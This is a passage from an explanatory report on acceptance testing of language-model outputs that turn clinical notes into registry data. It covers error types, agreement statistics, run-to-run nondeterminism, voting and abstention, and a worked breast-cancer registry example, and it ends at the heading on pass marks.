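# Acceptance Testing of Generative AI Outputs for Clinical Data

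## What has to be tested before model text becomes clinical data

An acceptance test has a pass mark fixed in advance and determines whether a system may go into use. The idea comes from software engineering, where customers test a new program before taking it over. Hospitals, disease registries and drug companies now need acceptance tests for large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use these models to turn free-text medical records into data such as database fields, summaries and lists of patients who qualify for a study. A model's outputs must pass the test before they enter a data pipeline, the chain of programs and people that carries a fact from a doctor's note to whoever uses it later.

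Most hospital data is prose. *Combining Clinician Expertise with Prompt Engineering enhances Small Language Models Reliability* (Corso, Peppoloni and colleagues, 2025) puts the unstructured share at about 80%. Traditionally, a trained person called an abstractor reads the record and enters its facts into defined fields. *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* (Posta, Figler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this manual abstraction still predominates in registries and in research on past patients, although it is laborious and costly and its results vary.

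### One note, from clinic to cohort

Take an invented note from a lung cancer clinic:

> Ex-smoker, stopped 2009. Adenocarcinoma right lower lobe, 6 cm, thoracic wall involvement. 15 mm right adrenal lesion. MRI head: no evidence of metastasis. Mother had diabetes. Start pembrolizumab next week.

A registry sends this note to a language model with a list of fields to fill in. Part of the resulting database row might look like this.

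| Words in the note | Field | Right entry | A plausible wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ex-smoker, stopped 2009" | Smoking | former | current |
| "6 cm, thoracic wall involvement" | Tumour stage (T) | T3 | not mentioned |
| "no evidence of metastasis" | Brain metastasis | no | yes |
| "Mother had diabetes" | Diabetes | not mentioned | yes |

*A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of such an extraction, and the wrong entries can be grouped by stage. Entity recognition picks out the relevant terms, such as "adenocarcinoma". Term normalisation maps different wordings of one disease to one standard code. Assertion detection determines whether a finding is present, absent or uncertain, and an error there turns "no evidence of metastasis" into a metastasis. Relation extraction links each finding to the person it concerns,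 in this case the diabetes to the mother. The values must then fit the schema, the database's list of fields and permitted entries. A language model may do all of this in one pass, without visible stages, but the kinds of error are the same.

The tumour stage is hard to extract for a different reason. The note never contains the code "T3", so a reader has to know the staging rules to infer it. When Corso and colleagues ran small, locally installed models on Italian lung cancer records, their best model got the T stage right in only 39 to 48% of cases. Extraction was perfect on 54 pathology reports that gave the stage in a structured form.

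An error can also be in the record before the model reads it. In Healthwatch England's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025), 29% of the people who had noticed inaccuracies in their records said that a diagnosed condition was missing. Some of those gaps may be in the NHS App and not in the record, since the app shows patients only a summary. Notes are increasingly written by models too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, have put wrong drug names and diagnoses into NHS records. *英國NHS警告：AI醫療記錄系統出錯，誤記藥物與診斷恐危及病人安全* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper article in 星島日報, describes a scribe that turned "no demyelination" (no loss of the insulation around the nerves) into serious nerve damage. A test that compares outputs with notes will miss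 all of these errors, because an output can have perfect grounding, meaning a correct link to the passage that supports it, and still be false.

Suppose the hospital also asks for a summary. The model might leave out the adrenal lesion, which is an omission, or add diabetes to the patient's own history, which is a hallucination, meaning a statement that the source does not support. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a much worse hallucination. A London man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but a summary in his record by Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health, included type 2 diabetes, "likely angina", and a list of drugs and doses. It also gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

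Errors in cohort selection tend to be harder to notice than an error that sends the patient a letter. If a drug company wants to study patients who start immunotherapy without brain metastases, the patient in the invented note belongs in the study, but a wrong "yes" in the brain metastases field would exclude him. The statistician who analyzes the data won't notice the missing row. People also don't always check the extracted data before it is used. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* describes a system that extracts variables from emergency department notes and feeds them to a program that predicts stroke outcomes, with no manual curation in between.

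### Why the ordinary software test breaks down

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the instruction, the note and the text it has written so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. The pick usually involves a random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. One different token early on can change everything after it. Even at temperature zero, where the software should always pick the most probable token, repeated queries can give different outputs, for reasons covered in the next section.

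The outputs are also open-ended, so nobody can list them all beforehand. For the same patient, "former smoker" and "gave up smoking in 2009" can both be right. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) contrasts this with traditional software, whose outputs typically come from a predefined, finite set, and notes that exact matching is much less effective when one input has several valid outputs.

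A program that calculates body mass index must return 20 for a weight of 80 kg and a height of 2 m. The tester needs to compare the output with that number only once, because the same code will return 20 every time. With a language model, a correct output in unexpected words fails the comparison, and passing once is weak evidence that the model will pass again. Forcing the model to choose from a short list of entries, as Corso and colleagues did, solves the wording problem but does not improve repeatability.

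Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, propose treating correctness as a distribution of outcomes. They distinguish checks on a single output from verdicts that pool many runs, and they looked for pooled verdicts in six popular open-source testing tools. Several could report a pass rate over a set of inputs, but none had an explicit way to handle repeated runs of the same input. If each of 200 notes is run only once, a tester can't tell whether a 95% pass rate comes from a model that always fails on the same ten notes or from one that occasionally fails on any of them, and the two models would need different repairs.

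### Outputs that vary and questions without an agreed answer

Nondeterminism, meaning that identical inputs can give different outputs, is only one reason model text is hard to score, and it can occur even where scoring is easy. For example, the MRI sentence in the invented note is unambiguous. If five runs give "no" four times and "yes" once, the "yes" is wrong, and the tester needs to know how often that happens.

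One oncologist would record this patient's 15 mm adrenal lesion as spread in the field for distant metastasis, while another would wait for further imaging. The model might return "yes" in all of a hundred runs, but that consistency would not resolve the disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) addresses such items, which have several "correct" ratings because the criteria are ambiguous or because experts disagree on principle. The paper is about validating LLM judges, second models that grade the first one's outputs, but the same difficulty arises when people do the grading.

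Tighter settings and repeated runs help with variation but not with disagreement, which calls for a more precise definition, a panel of experts, or a scoring rule that accepts more than one answer.

Sometimes a convention determines the agreed answer. Corso and colleagues allowed "not mentioned" as an entry for eight of their eleven fields, but for metastases in bone, brain and liver they entered "no" when the note didn't mention them. The invented note doesn't mention bones, so "no" is the correct entry for bone metastasis under this rule and would be an error under the rule for the other eight fields. The convention makes scoring possible, but a "no" in that column can mean either that a doctor looked and found nothing or that nobody wrote anything down.

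### Scoring against a reference standard

To score outputs, a tester needs a reference standard, a set of answers treated as correct. Human experts usually produce it, and they make mistakes. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008 and found an error rate of 6.57% for record abstraction, against 0.29% for single data entry. If abstractors with that error rate produced the reference standard, a flawless model would appear to get about one field in fifteen wrong. Abstractors can do better with formal training and continuous quality control. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* reports rates of 1.04% to 2.57% in a study that had both. The lower figure counts every field and the higher one counts only fields with something in them, so the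 choice of denominator alone more than doubles the rate.

Another option is to choose the answers first and then write artificial notes to fit them. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on behavioural health notes, does this. It rightly presents its scores as proof that the workflow runs and doesn't claim accuracy on real notes.

Suppose a reference standard exists for 125 notes from a clinic for advanced cancer, and the field is "has the cancer spread?". The counts below come from a worked example for two raters in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008), with the labels changed.

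| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: yes** | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| **Reference: no** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | 120 | 5 | 125 |

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" entries that are also "yes" in the reference, here 118 of 120, or 98.3%. Recall is the share of the reference's "yes" entries that the model found, here 118 of 123, or 95.9%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.97. Plain agreement is 118 of 125, or 94.4%.

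The model missed both patients whose cancer had not spread, even though those results look excellent. With "no" as the answer of interest, precision is 0 of 5, recall is 0 of 2 and F1 is zero.

Chance-corrected agreement is meant to discount the matches that two raters would reach by chance. Both common measures have the form (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), but they estimate chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa multiplies the raters' own rates. The reference has "yes" in 98.4% of notes and the model in 96%, so they would match by chance on 0.984 × 0.96 + 0.016 × 0.04 = 94.5% of notes. Observed agreement is slightly lower, so kappa is −0.02.

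Gwet considers such a result absurd and proposes another coefficient, AC1. Its premise is that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. Guessing spreads answers evenly, so a lopsided table suggests little guessing. Chance agreement is then 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "yes" answers, here 0.972. That gives a chance agreement of 5.4% and an AC1 of 0.94.

The same pattern appears in real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. Nearly every answer was "individuals" when they classified whether a trial randomised individuals or communities. Agreement on that question was 84%, but kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Answers on trial quality split more evenly, and kappa was 0.74 and AC1 0.75. Zec and colleagues conclude that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

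That advice looks too generous for an acceptance test. A program that returned "yes" for all 125 notes without reading them would score an AC1 of 0.98, an F1 of 0.99 and a kappa of exactly zero. Or suppose the table shows two reviewers marking model outputs "correct" or "incorrect". They agree on 94.4% because nearly all the outputs are correct, but between them they flagged seven outputs and never the same one. The low kappa reflects that these 125 outputs give no sign that the reviewers can recognise the same error, but it is not evidence that the model is bad. Two or five rare cases are too few to establish much either way, so the counts should always be reported with the coefficient. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the verbal labels researchers attach to kappa, such as "substantial" for values above 0.60, do not apply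 to AC1.

Plain accuracy has the same weakness. In Corso and colleagues' main patient group, 90.4% had stage IV cancer, and their best model reached 90 to 91% accuracy on stage when the prompt included examples. Labeling every patient stage IV would have been about as accurate.

### The system, the single output and the stored file

An acceptance test evaluates a whole system, while a record-level check evaluates each output as it arrives and accepts it, rejects it or sends it to a person. Sugihara and colleagues describe several such checks. Software can confirm that required fields are present and codes are valid, apply local rules (a malignant diagnosis must come with a treatment plan), and store the source passage next to each value. These checks catch malformed rows, but a wrong "yes" for brain metastasis that is correctly formatted and linked to the words "no evidence of metastasis"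 will pass unless a person or a program compares it with the passage.

Acceptance tests and record-level checks cannot replace each other. An acceptance test may establish that about two rows in a hundred are wrong without identifying them, while record-level checks stop particular rows but leave the error rate among the rest unknown. The pass mark can also differ by requirement. Dobslaw and colleagues suggest failing the system on any single violation of an absolute requirement and setting a minimum pass rate where occasional failures are tolerable.

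The check on each record also needs testing. At the London practice, a person had to review every document before filing it. According to an NHS representative quoted by Nolan, a staff member noticed the errors in the false summary and began to correct them, but got distracted and saved the original version. A score for the model alone could not have predicted that. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, covers whole applications and not just the models inside them. Dobslaw and colleagues treat any change of model, prompt or temperature setting as creating a new system under test, so an acceptance result applies only to one configuration.

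Some projects only need to test the outputs they already have. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* (Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extraction built for a retrospective cohort study of lymphedema, a chronic swelling. If a team doing this kind of study runs the model once, stores the file and never regenerates it, run-to-run variation doesn't matter for that file. The team needs to know how many of the stored values are wrong, and can use the measure that Garza and colleagues use for any research database, which is errors found divided by values inspected. Ten errors in a random sample of 500 values give an error rate of 2%. If the team later runs the model on another hundred patients and adds the rows, the 2% doesn't cover the new rows.

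## How much outputs vary when the same record is run again

A registry that keeps adding patients, or has to regenerate old rows after a crash, needs the model to give the same entry when it processes the same note again, but often the entry changes. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws tokens at random. The rest comes from how shared servers do arithmetic, which registry staff usually can't see or control.

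### Sampling and temperature

Before each token, the model computes a score z for every candidate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the formula that turns these scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that at a temperature (T) of 1, the model gives "no" a probability of 90% and "yes" 10% for brain metastasis in the invented clinic note, or odds of 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so they are 81 to 1 at T = 0.5, and at T = 0.1 "yes" almost never appears. But if the probabilities start at 51% and 49%, lowering the temperature to 0.1 only moves them to about 60% and 40%. A low temperature therefore makes outputs consistent for clear records but helps much less with ambiguous ones.

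The formula has no value at T = 0, so the software takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Many current models don't offer this setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, reports this problem with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as unsupported for these models, and OpenAI's own interface returns an error. DeepSeek's interface accepts the setting without an error but ignores it. Two identical requests to DeepSeek's R1 model with temperature set to zero produced the same final answer but differently worded derivations.

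### Why outputs still vary at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model's scores are sums of thousands of terms, and graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums into blocks to save time.

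Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes between two identical requests. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, rejects that explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), because repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time, even with parallel threads. The company attributes the change to batching, in which a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together. The size of the group determines how the software splits the sums, so the order can change with the number of other customers' requests, even when the hospital's request is the same.

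To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones that add in the same order regardless of group size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. Batch-invariant kernels are slower; in a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same problem and remedy for another widely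 used serving program.

Two later experiments support the batching explanation. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran three clinical prompts on two small models at temperature zero, with and without a fixed random seed, for twelve combinations in all. When a local GPU handled one request at a time, each combination gave 20 identical outputs. When it handled other requests at the same time, four of the twelve gave two or three versions. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, switched batch invariance on and off on a single server while eight senders submitted requests at once. All 350 outputs matched with it on, but with it off the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the conclusion on five. Processing took 18% longer with batch invariance on.

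Hardware adds to this variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that a vendor is likely to route successive requests to different GPUs. When Suzuki moved a deterministic system to another model of GPU, 30 of 650 labels changed although the prompts were identical. Two machines with the new GPU gave identical results, so the changes came from the switch in GPU model rather than random noise.

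Rounding errors are tiny, so they only matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. After that token, the two outputs can differ greatly. On a small set of competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed this variation. On a larger set of problems, the spread was about one point even with 16 bits.

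*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the probabilities directly and found that this numerical noise hardly changes those close to 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The sentence "no evidence of metastasis" is therefore likely to produce the same entry on each run, while the entry for the 15 mm adrenal lesion is likely to vary.

### What counts as a different output

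The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on AI-enabled medical software defines repeatability as the agreement of repeated measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility as their agreement under different conditions that the tester specifies beforehand. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) adopt both definitions in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, and they vary the prompt to test reproducibility. A registry could equally vary the day, the server or the GPU.

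For a field with a fixed list of entries, a tester can measure either property by reporting the share of records whose entry changed at least once or the probability that two runs of the same record differ. The first figure rises with the number of runs. If a model gives a wrong yes/no entry 4% of the time on every record, 18.5% of records will show a change in five runs and 33.5% in ten. The chance that any two runs differ is 7.7% in both cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues prefer the pairwise figure because readers can use it to compare studies with different numbers of runs. With either measure, ten runs of one note count as one note in the sample size.

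In free text, variation in wording should be distinguished from variation in meaning, because most changes of wording don't change the meaning. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, asked five models 100 consumer health questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the question set, 76 to 99% of the answers were unique. But their average similarity in meaning was 0.94 to 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, as scored by a program that compares numerical representations of the words.

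Buskila warns that such scores have a high floor. In the same paper, the measure gave the models 0.84 to 0.85 when it compared their answers with the reference answers, while an LLM judge rated the correctness of those answers between 0.45 and 0.76. Shyr and colleagues' score for semantic repeatability would also give 0.5 to two outputs with no similarity, because it averages the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs and rescales it from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. In clinical data, a single "no" can reverse a finding while leaving nearly all the words in place, so it is safer to turn each text into the facts it states and count how many of those change.

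Shyr and colleagues also compute an internal measure from the spread of the model's token probabilities. It can show that a model was close to giving another diagnosis even when the printed answers agree. A model under greedy decoding could print the same text every time and still score poorly, so the measure reflects the model's confidence in its words more than how much its output varied.

### What repeated runs found

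Outputs vary least when models answer short questions about clinic notes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 patient notes from a clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Each model answered ten yes/no questions about each note ten times, for 10,000 calls per model. The models that could be run at temperature zero gave the same answer almost 100% of the time. The reasoning models, whose temperature was fixed at 1, did so 93 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and question. Chen and colleagues conclude that a single call per note would probably be enough at temperature zero.

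I would not extend that advice to other tasks or to newer models.

Suzuki's main experiment tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each accessed through two routes, for a total of fourteen commercial deployments. Each deployment received 70 prompts built from public FDA documents on blood glucose meters, five times on each of two days. The model had to label a requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine, and to quote its evidence. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accept the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Twelve of the fourteen deployments changed at least one label between runs.

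Claude Opus 5.5 gave all three possible labels when it received the same request five times in one day. The requirement was that a study use at least two meters and take at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run the model answered "satisfied" and cited a precision study with ten meters. In the next it answered "not satisfied" and cited a different study in the same document, in which five meters took two readings each. In the other three runs it answered "cannot determine".

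Suzuki also counted changes in wording separately from changes in substance. Through Anthropic's own interface, Claude Opus 5.5's full text varied within a day on all 70 prompts, the passages it cited on 23, and the label on 11. A registry that stores only the label would therefore record changes on just 11 prompts, though an auditor checking the grounding would find different citations on 23.

Testing on one day can miss some variation. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but one or two labels, depending on the route, differed between the two days under the same model name. Five runs without a label change are weak evidence that any single prompt is stable, since Suzuki calculates that they only rule out a change probability above 45% per run. Turning reasoning down raised the number of prompts with changed labels in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it, including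 from 14 to 42 for GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's interface.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how often their answers change between runs. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, asked models to predict from other questionnaires whether a student would score above the cutoff on a depression scale. GPT-5.4 mini was right for 77.4% of 2,258 students and Gemini 3 Flash for 77.5%. Over ten calls at a temperature of 0.1, GPT's answer changed for 23.6% of the students and Gemini's for 1.5%.

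The models returned probabilities, which the researchers converted to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. GPT's answers changed most often for students near that threshold. All 47 students whose median probability was within 0.05 of it got both yes and no, compared with 51 of the 1,497 students at least 0.20 away. Setting the temperature to zero made no clear difference. In a subset of 400 students with five calls each, GPT's answers changed for 15.5% of students at temperature zero and 16.5% at 0.1.

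Differences between runs matter more when the model acts on the record. In their main experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested agents, models that look up patient data and place orders, in a simulated record system. Two small models attempted 50 tasks five times each at two temperatures, on a local GPU without other traffic. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and the set of orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, the runs differed in a clinical code, a recorded value or a dose. For example, one run filed a blood pressure of 118/77 under the code for systolic pressure, another filed 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and a third filed 77 under the diastolic code. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark failed all five runs, so its score did not show the differences between them.

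At a near-zero temperature, neither model changed the clinical content of an order, though some orders still went to different addresses in the record system. The changes were even milder when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran other traffic on the server. Three versions of a triage answer recommended the same action in different words, and a prompt that asked only for a laboratory value never varied. Short, clearly documented fields seem much less likely to vary than open-ended text, though Suzuki's labels show that a short answer can still vary when the model has to search long documents for evidence.

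### Two systems with the same error rate

Two systems that fill in a yes/no field can have the same average error rate of 4% but differ in how much their outputs vary between runs. A stable system is wrong on the same 4% of records every time, while an erratic system has a 4% chance of error on each record, independently in each run.

If each record is run three times and the majority answer is kept, the erratic system is wrong when exactly two runs are wrong or all three are. The probability of this is 3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ = 0.0047, or about 0.5%. The stable system gives the same answer all three times, so its error rate stays at 4%.

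| | Stable system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a single run | 4% | 4% |
| Error after a majority vote of three | 4% | 0.47% |
| Error after a majority vote of five | 4% | 0.06% |
| Records on which three runs disagree | none | 11.5% |
| Records with three matching wrong entries | 4% | 0.006% |

Real systems make both kinds of error, and voting can make results worse. If the model is wrong 60% of the time on a record, a majority vote of three runs is wrong 65% of the time.

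Stable errors arise because every run uses the same model, prompt and note. If the prompt doesn't specify that a mother's diabetes doesn't count, the model may make the same mistake in all ten runs, so the repeats are not ten independent opinions. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 tests of twelve models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, gave almost perfectly consistent answers at temperature zero but was right only 70.2% of the time. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, was right 97.5% of the time at a temperature of 1. Shyr and colleagues ran each combination of case, prompt and model 100 times and likewise found no correlation between diagnostic accuracy and either repeatability or reproducibility.

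Gemini, the steadier model in Yang and colleagues' study, was wrong about 22.5% of the students but changed its answer for only 1.5%, so roughly 21% must have received the same wrong answer every time. Repeating the call would not identify these students. Some of the errors are unavoidable, since no questionnaire perfectly predicts the score on another.

Repeatability is still useful. As Suzuki argues, if a system is deterministic, any difference in output after the prompt or document changes is due to that change, and an auditor can regenerate a stored output exactly. Whether regulators should require repeatability is a separate question, discussed with the draft European rule.

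### Voting, semantic entropy and abstention

Taking the majority answer from ten calls costs ten times as much as a single call, and it did little for the two models here on which researchers tested it. Yang and colleagues compared the majority answer with the average single call, using macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". GPT's score rose from 0.730 to 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain included zero. Gemini's gain was smaller. GPT changed many of its answers between runs, but evidently mostly where it was close to guessing, so the majority answer in those cases was also close to a guess.

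Another option is to use disagreement as a warning, which semantic entropy does for free text. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten differently worded answers that all mean "former smoker" form one group and score 0. If nine mean "former" and one means "current", the score is 0.47, and an even split on whether the adrenal lesion is a metastasis scores 1. Grouping keeps differences in wording from raising the score, but a second model usually does it and can make mistakes. The method also needs a setting at which the answers can vary. For a field with fixed entries, grouping is unnecessary and the score is the entropy of the entries.

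A high score can then trigger abstention, a record-level check that withholds the entry and sends the record to a person. In the worked example, requiring three matching runs would send 11.5% of the erratic system's records to a reviewer and remove nearly all of its errors. Yang and colleagues tried a related rule on GPT's real outputs, deferring students whose median probability was close to 0.5. A margin of 0.10 deferred 7.8% of the students and caught 31% of the unstable cases. Widening it to 0.20 caught 90% but sent a third of all students to review. The 31% and 90% are shares of unstable answers, not of wrong answers.

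Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting the threshold. The team takes past records with settled answers, runs the system several times on each, and counts how many wrong entries each possible threshold would have let through. It then picks the most lenient threshold at which (errors let through + 1) ÷ (records + 1) stays within the tolerated rate, provided that every stricter threshold does too. With 500 records and a tolerated rate of 2%, the threshold can let through at most nine errors, because 10 ÷ 501 is just under 2%. The expected share of future records with an accepted wrong entry is then at most 2%.

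The guarantee has three limits. It covers all records, including those that go to a person, so if the system accepts only 60% of them, the error rate among accepted entries could be 3.3%. It is also an average over all the sets of past records the team might have drawn, so a particular hospital can do worse. Most importantly, it assumes that a new record could just as well have come from the same pool as the past ones. A new clinic, a new note template or a vendor's update to the model can break that assumption, and the formula does not detect this.

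The method also can't detect errors that a system repeats on every run. The stable system's answers are always unanimous, so any threshold that accepts unanimous answers would let through about 20 wrong entries in the 500 past records. Meeting the 2% target would require sending every record to a person.

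## An acceptance test for one extracted variable, worked through

Errors that a system repeats on every run show up only when someone compares its entries with settled answers. An acceptance test makes this comparison on a sample of records, and it is easiest to follow for a single yes/no field. Suppose the staff of a breast cancer registry with 10,000 patients want a language model to fill in "metastatic disease at diagnosis", meaning that the cancer had already spread to distant organs. In this invented registry, 570 patients had such disease. Before anyone sees a result, the staff have to define an error, set a tolerable error rate, choose the records, set the pass mark and decide what happens if the system fails.

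### What counts as an error

"At diagnosis" needs a time limit, because the first scans can take weeks. *Determinants of synchronous and metachronous metastatic breast cancer (2000–2024)* uses 92 days, the cutoff in all German cancer registries, and counts a metastasis only if the patient had not yet started systemic treatment such as chemotherapy. Under that rule, if a patient is diagnosed on 1 March and a scan shows liver metastases on 20 May, the correct answer is "yes" if she has not started systemic treatment and "no" if she began chemotherapy in April. For colorectal cancer, some definitions allow up to six months, according to *Nomograms predicting Overall Survival and Cancer-specific Survival for Synchronous Colorectal Liver-limited Metastasis*. If the prompt and the reviewers follow different rules, the test will count differences of definition as errors.

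The registry's existing entries are a poor reference standard because registry fields record metastasis status inconsistently, as Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*. Experts therefore have to read the sampled records, and when the tolerable rate is low, even their rare mistakes can change the result.

One remedy is to go back to the record whenever the model and the reviewer disagree. *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022) did this with pairs of human abstractors in a study of newborns exposed to opioids. Their entries differed 2,394 times, but only 573 of those differences were errors by the first abstractor. The method still misses any error that both readers make.

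The staff also need a rule for unclear records. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), three doctors checked data that language models had extracted from hospital discharge summaries, and they could mark items as ambiguous. The accuracy figures leave those items out. This hardly matters for most sections, but the doctors marked 24% of the discharge medication items as ambiguous, largely because one doctor did so whenever the note gave no drug strength. Reported accuracy for that section was 97.2%, but it would be about 74% if ambiguous items counted as errors. Neither figure is clearly right, so the registry should choose its rule before it knows which rule would let the system pass.

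### Valid format is not truth

Software can check every output against the schema with little effort, but passing this check does not show that the extracted values are correct. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) measured how often standard software could read the outputs of seven small models on 105 clinical notes. With an open-ended prompt and the common JSON format, the software could read 59.8% of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 100% from Phi-4. Typical failures were endless repetition and missing quotation marks around values such as "128/68". The researchers did not check whether the extracted content was correct, so Phi-4's values could have had any error rate.

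Schwethelm and colleagues checked both. Their system restricted the model to outputs that fit the schema, ran further validation rules, and tried again whenever an output broke one, so every stored row had a valid format. Across 13,744 judgments on single items, the doctors still recorded 231 omissions, 157 wrong attributes, 42 changes of meaning and 14 fabrications. For example, the system turned "Stents x2", written without a location, into coronary artery stents, and a single dose of furosemide into a daily one.

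### The tolerable rate depends on the use

Suppose the model makes 100 errors in the 10,000 records, a rate of 1%, and all of them are missed metastases. The registry wants to study survival among patients whose cancer had not spread. That group would wrongly include 100 patients, about 1% of the group. If 10% of patients without metastases and 70% of those with them die within five years, measured mortality rises from 10% to about 10.6%. The 1% error rate is acceptable if the researchers can tolerate that increase.

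The same 100 errors would do much more damage to a study of metastatic patients, which would lose 100 of its 570 patients, more than a sixth. If the model instead wrongly entered "yes" for 100 patients, 15% of the study's patients would be there by mistake. *Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data* gives a template for evaluating a very similar field. For selecting a metastatic cohort, it emphasises recall and precision, which it calls sensitivity and positive predictive value.

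Human error rates are another reference point. Garza and colleagues set their limit at 4.93% before data collection began, and published error rates for abstraction range from 0.7% to 27.8%, according to *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*. A 1% limit is therefore strict, but the survival study gives a reason for it. The rest of this example uses the 1% limit.

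### Choosing the records

The test set should be a random sample of patients from the registry, excluding anyone whose records were used to develop the prompt. Convenience samples, such as recent patients or those with complete files, tend to leave out the records that cause trouble. The system also has to be frozen before the test, as it was for the doctors' review of MIMIC-Note-Extract.

Artificial records like those in the behavioural health tutorial can replace real ones without risking patients' privacy, but models can score much higher on them than on real records. Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, tested seven models on 864 synthetic cases and on 90 real breast cancer pathology reports from the Mayo Clinic, in which experts had annotated 6,651 fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.0% on the synthetic cases and 87.7%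 on the real reports. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93.8% to 61.8%.

Those pairs of figures somewhat overstate the drop. The synthetic score is accuracy, which also counts fields correctly left empty, while the real-world score is recall on fields that had a value. Recall fell from 97.8% to 87.7% for Gemini and from 90.2% to 61.8% for Llama, so the gaps are 10 and 28 points instead of 11 and 32, still far too large for a test with a limit of 1%. The real-world figures also leave out any values a model invented for absent fields, because the experts annotated only the fields present in a report.

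The synthetic cases did rank the models correctly, with all seven in the same order on both sets. This suggests that synthetic cases can help a registry choose between candidate models, although they can't show that the top-ranked model is good enough.

### The pass mark

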